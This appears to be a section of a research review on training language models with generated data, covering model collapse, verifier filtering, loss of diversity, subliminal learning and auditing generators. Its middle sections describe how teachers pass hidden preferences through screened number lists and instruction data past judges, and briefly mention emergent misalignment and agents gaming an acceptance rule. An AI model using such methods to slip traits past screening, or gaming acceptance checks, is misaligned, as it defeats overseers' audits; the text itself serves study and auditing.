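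Rare categories are more easily lost. A type of task that makes up 1% of a dataset has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. If it is absent, a model that only copies the frequencies in that sample will never produce it again. Suresh and colleagues show that a word with λ appearances in the original data survives k rounds of training on generated data with a probability of at least about 1 − e^(−λ/k). After ten rounds, this lower bound is about 63% for a word that appeared ten times and 10% for a word that appeared once.

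Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text. The model generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block, and these continuations became the next generation's training data. Fine-tuning on real text lowered the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, were 20 to 28 points worse. The ninth generation continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

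When each generation of models also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. But that run made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so probably sped up the loss of unusual text.

### Keeping the original data

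Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next model's test loss rose. When they were added to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was generated.)

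Having more data explains only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when an entirely generated dataset grew at the same rate. The theory for a simple linear model shows the same pattern. The table gives the approximate error relative to a model trained on the original data:

| Training data in round n | Error | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
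| Newest generated data only | n | 10 | 100 |
| Newest generated data only, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and everything generated since | At most 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data prevents the worst loss but not all of it. Models that generate human faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. R-Zero is closer to the first row of the table, since each round trains the solver only on new questions.

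### When a verifier helps

A developer can also filter each round's data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a verifier accepts or rejects each generated example, and the model retrains on those that pass. For a linear model, the researchers prove that one round reduces the error if the verifier is accurate enough and enough examples pass. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate of the correct parameters, even if that estimate is wrong.

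Suppose the right value is 10, the verifier's belief is centred on 9, and each round halves the model's distance from 9 (an invented rate):

| Starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Good | 10.5 | 9.75 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9 |

The poor model performs best after two rounds and then declines, but it still ends up better than it began. The good model improves once and then falls below its starting level. A fixed verifier can therefore help a weak model and later hold back a stronger one.

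Yi and colleagues saw early gains in practice too. They had a small language model summarise news articles and kept the 12.5% of summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. Retraining on these improved the model for several rounds before its scores levelled off, whereas retraining without the filter brought no meaningful gain. The filter used the human summaries, so it added information the model didn't have. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of generated data worked better than training on the full human-written dataset.

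### Varied wording and varied tasks

Generated instructions are almost as diverse as human ones by one common measure. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) sampled 10,000 instructions from each of several datasets, compared the embeddings of every pair and subtracted the average similarity from 1. The real conversations in WildChat scored 0.93, Magpie's instructions 0.92 and Evol-Instruct's 0.88.

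Embeddings mix together a task's topic, its wording and the work it requires, however. Consider two questions:

- A farmer has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many are rabbits?
- A car park holds motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles with 94 wheels. How many are cars?

The two problems share few words, but both need the same two equations and have the same answer, 12. A model that has learned to solve one gains little from the other.

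Generated data looks worse when judged by types of task than by embedding scores. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), about 49% of human-written mathematics problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of generated ones. Problems asking students to analyse something and problems asking them to connect ideas each made up less than 1% of the generated set. In feedback on essays, the models' comments were 27% to 50% more similar to one another than people's were, and 48% to 59% more similar after the researchers masked superficial differences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise found that tuned models' outputs still vary in wording but become more similar in meaning.

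Training a challenger can make this worse. R-Zero's repetition penalty doesn't stop its challenger from reusing earlier ideas in new words. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether new questions were equivalent to earlier ones. The share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% during training, even as the penalty fell.

The paper's method translates each question into a short program with the names removed, so two versions of the same problem, one about rabbits and one about cars, would look nearly identical. It penalises similarity between programs, including those from earlier rounds. Repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and a 4B model's mathematics score reached 52.6 after five rounds, compared with 42.9 for R-Zero. Replacing the program comparison with R-Zero's word-based comparison lowered the score by about two points.

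*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* forces variety more bluntly, by blocking a random part of the challenger's vocabulary in each batch. Blocking 25% of it raised an 8B solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered a 4B solver's from 38.3 to 36.5, apparently because the smaller model couldn't work around so many missing tokens.

Grounding generation in real texts can preserve variety without such penalties. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model rewrote real texts one at a time to remove toxic content. The rewritten set was slightly more diverse than the original and much more diverse than conversations generated without source texts. Diversity also seems to matter for training. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes sets of math problems generated from 0.1% to 10% of GSM8K's training questions. A set's measured diversity correlated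 with the performance of a small Llama model trained on it.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data that seems to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues lists of three-digit numbers.
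2. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student, starting from the same model as the teacher, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in an open Qwen model. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

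The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student that updated all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one that used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model, did so 87% of the time.

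Nief and colleagues had concluded from similar results that LoRA causes the effect. But Feng and colleagues found that full training can also transmit a preference if there is far more data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed the effect with full training in a 160-million-parameter model.

Tang and colleagues also tested how closely the teacher and student must be related. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For those students, they measured how much the animal's probability had risen above the matched control:

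| Teacher and student (small Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

So a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger.

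Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument explains why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output shifts by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its weights change by

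$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Training on lists of numbers can therefore move the student towards all of the teacher's changes, including a preference for cats. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, and it doesn't predict which preferences will become noticeable.

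It also can't explain transfer between different models. Simple frequencies may be part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number came first in a reply. These lists still transmitted 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

This matters for strict self-generation because the generator and the student come from the same model, which is when the effect is strongest. If they are exactly alike, Δ is zero and there is no new preference to transmit. But a generator usually works under special instructions, and in methods like R-Zero it has also been trained separately before it writes the data. Those differences could pass to the student along with the tasks. The experiments so far mostly involve harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours, so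 it is less clear how readily more serious traits would pass between models in ordinary training.

### What screening can miss

A related effect, called phantom transfer, occurs with ordinary instruction data. Feng and colleagues describe a teacher with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, that answers Alpaca's instructions. Rules and a judge that is told what to look for then remove answers that hint at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, sometimes even when they come from a different model family. Later work found that these answers keep faint traces that people and judges can often spot, so more careful reading might catch some of them, though it is unlikely to help with lists of numbers.

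Training on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have induced this even with harmless or semantically unrelated data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### What is known about agentic generators

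The experiments on model collapse and subliminal learning used models that wrote data in a single pass, so they don't show how strong either effect is when an agent researches, tests and revises each task. Searches, documents and program results can add information that a closed loop lacks, which should slow collapse. The evidence from agentic systems concerns other faults, such as Code-as-Task's filter favouring short tasks and Autodata's agents gaming the acceptance rule.

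Training the challenger, which requires no tools, narrows R-Zero's questions. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Absolute Zero's output also lost variety more slowly when the challenger was not trained.

Agents discard many tasks, and selection alone can pass on a preference. Feng and colleagues tested logit-linear selection, which chooses pairs of responses from an existing dataset by scoring how much an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher model towards the preferred response in each pair. If the teacher is twice as likely to give that response as the other without the instruction, and four times as likely with it, the score is log 4 − log 2 ≈ 0.69. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the preference, even though the teacher wrote none of the text. Agents' acceptance rules aren't designed to select such pairs, and these experiments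 didn't test whether ordinary filtering has a similar effect.

### Auditing a generator's records

An agent leaves more evidence than a script that sends one prompt, provided the developer keeps it. Different records would answer different questions:

| Record | What an auditor could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of every model | Whether the generator and student share a base model | Preferences that nobody has tested for |
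| Every prompt, including the solvers' and judge's | Whether someone requested a trait or told the weak solver to fail | Habits from the generator's own training |
| Rejected tasks, with scores and reasons | Whether the filter removed particular kinds of task | Why a judge really rejected a task, since its stated reason may be wrong |
| Sources, tool calls and test results | Whether the sources exist and the code ran | Whether the tests match what the instruction asks |
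| Changes to the acceptance rule | Whether standards became more lenient | Whether the accepted tasks train a better model |

Rejected tasks are particularly useful because the finished dataset can't show what the filter removed. If 30% of proposed tasks need several steps but only 5% of accepted ones do, the filter has narrowed the data.

Even complete records of the generator's steps would not show all of its influence. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that stated a preference for bears either at the beginning or at the end. The two groups of teachers showed about the same preference for bears, but those trained on documents that stated it at the beginning passed on much less of it. An auditor would therefore need to examine the generator's training data as well as its behaviour. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers share information about where text comes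 from, since it is unclear how anyone could track generated content at scale.

The auditor should also compare the trained student with a control trained on similar data from an unbiased generator. The choice of questions affects whether the test detects a bias. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in stories and other everyday replies.

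The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, can matter even more. Nief and colleagues trained one set of students on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With one LoRA setting, these students mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt and 1% under a prompt that called the model Qwen. An auditor who tested only under the Qwen prompt would have missed the preference.
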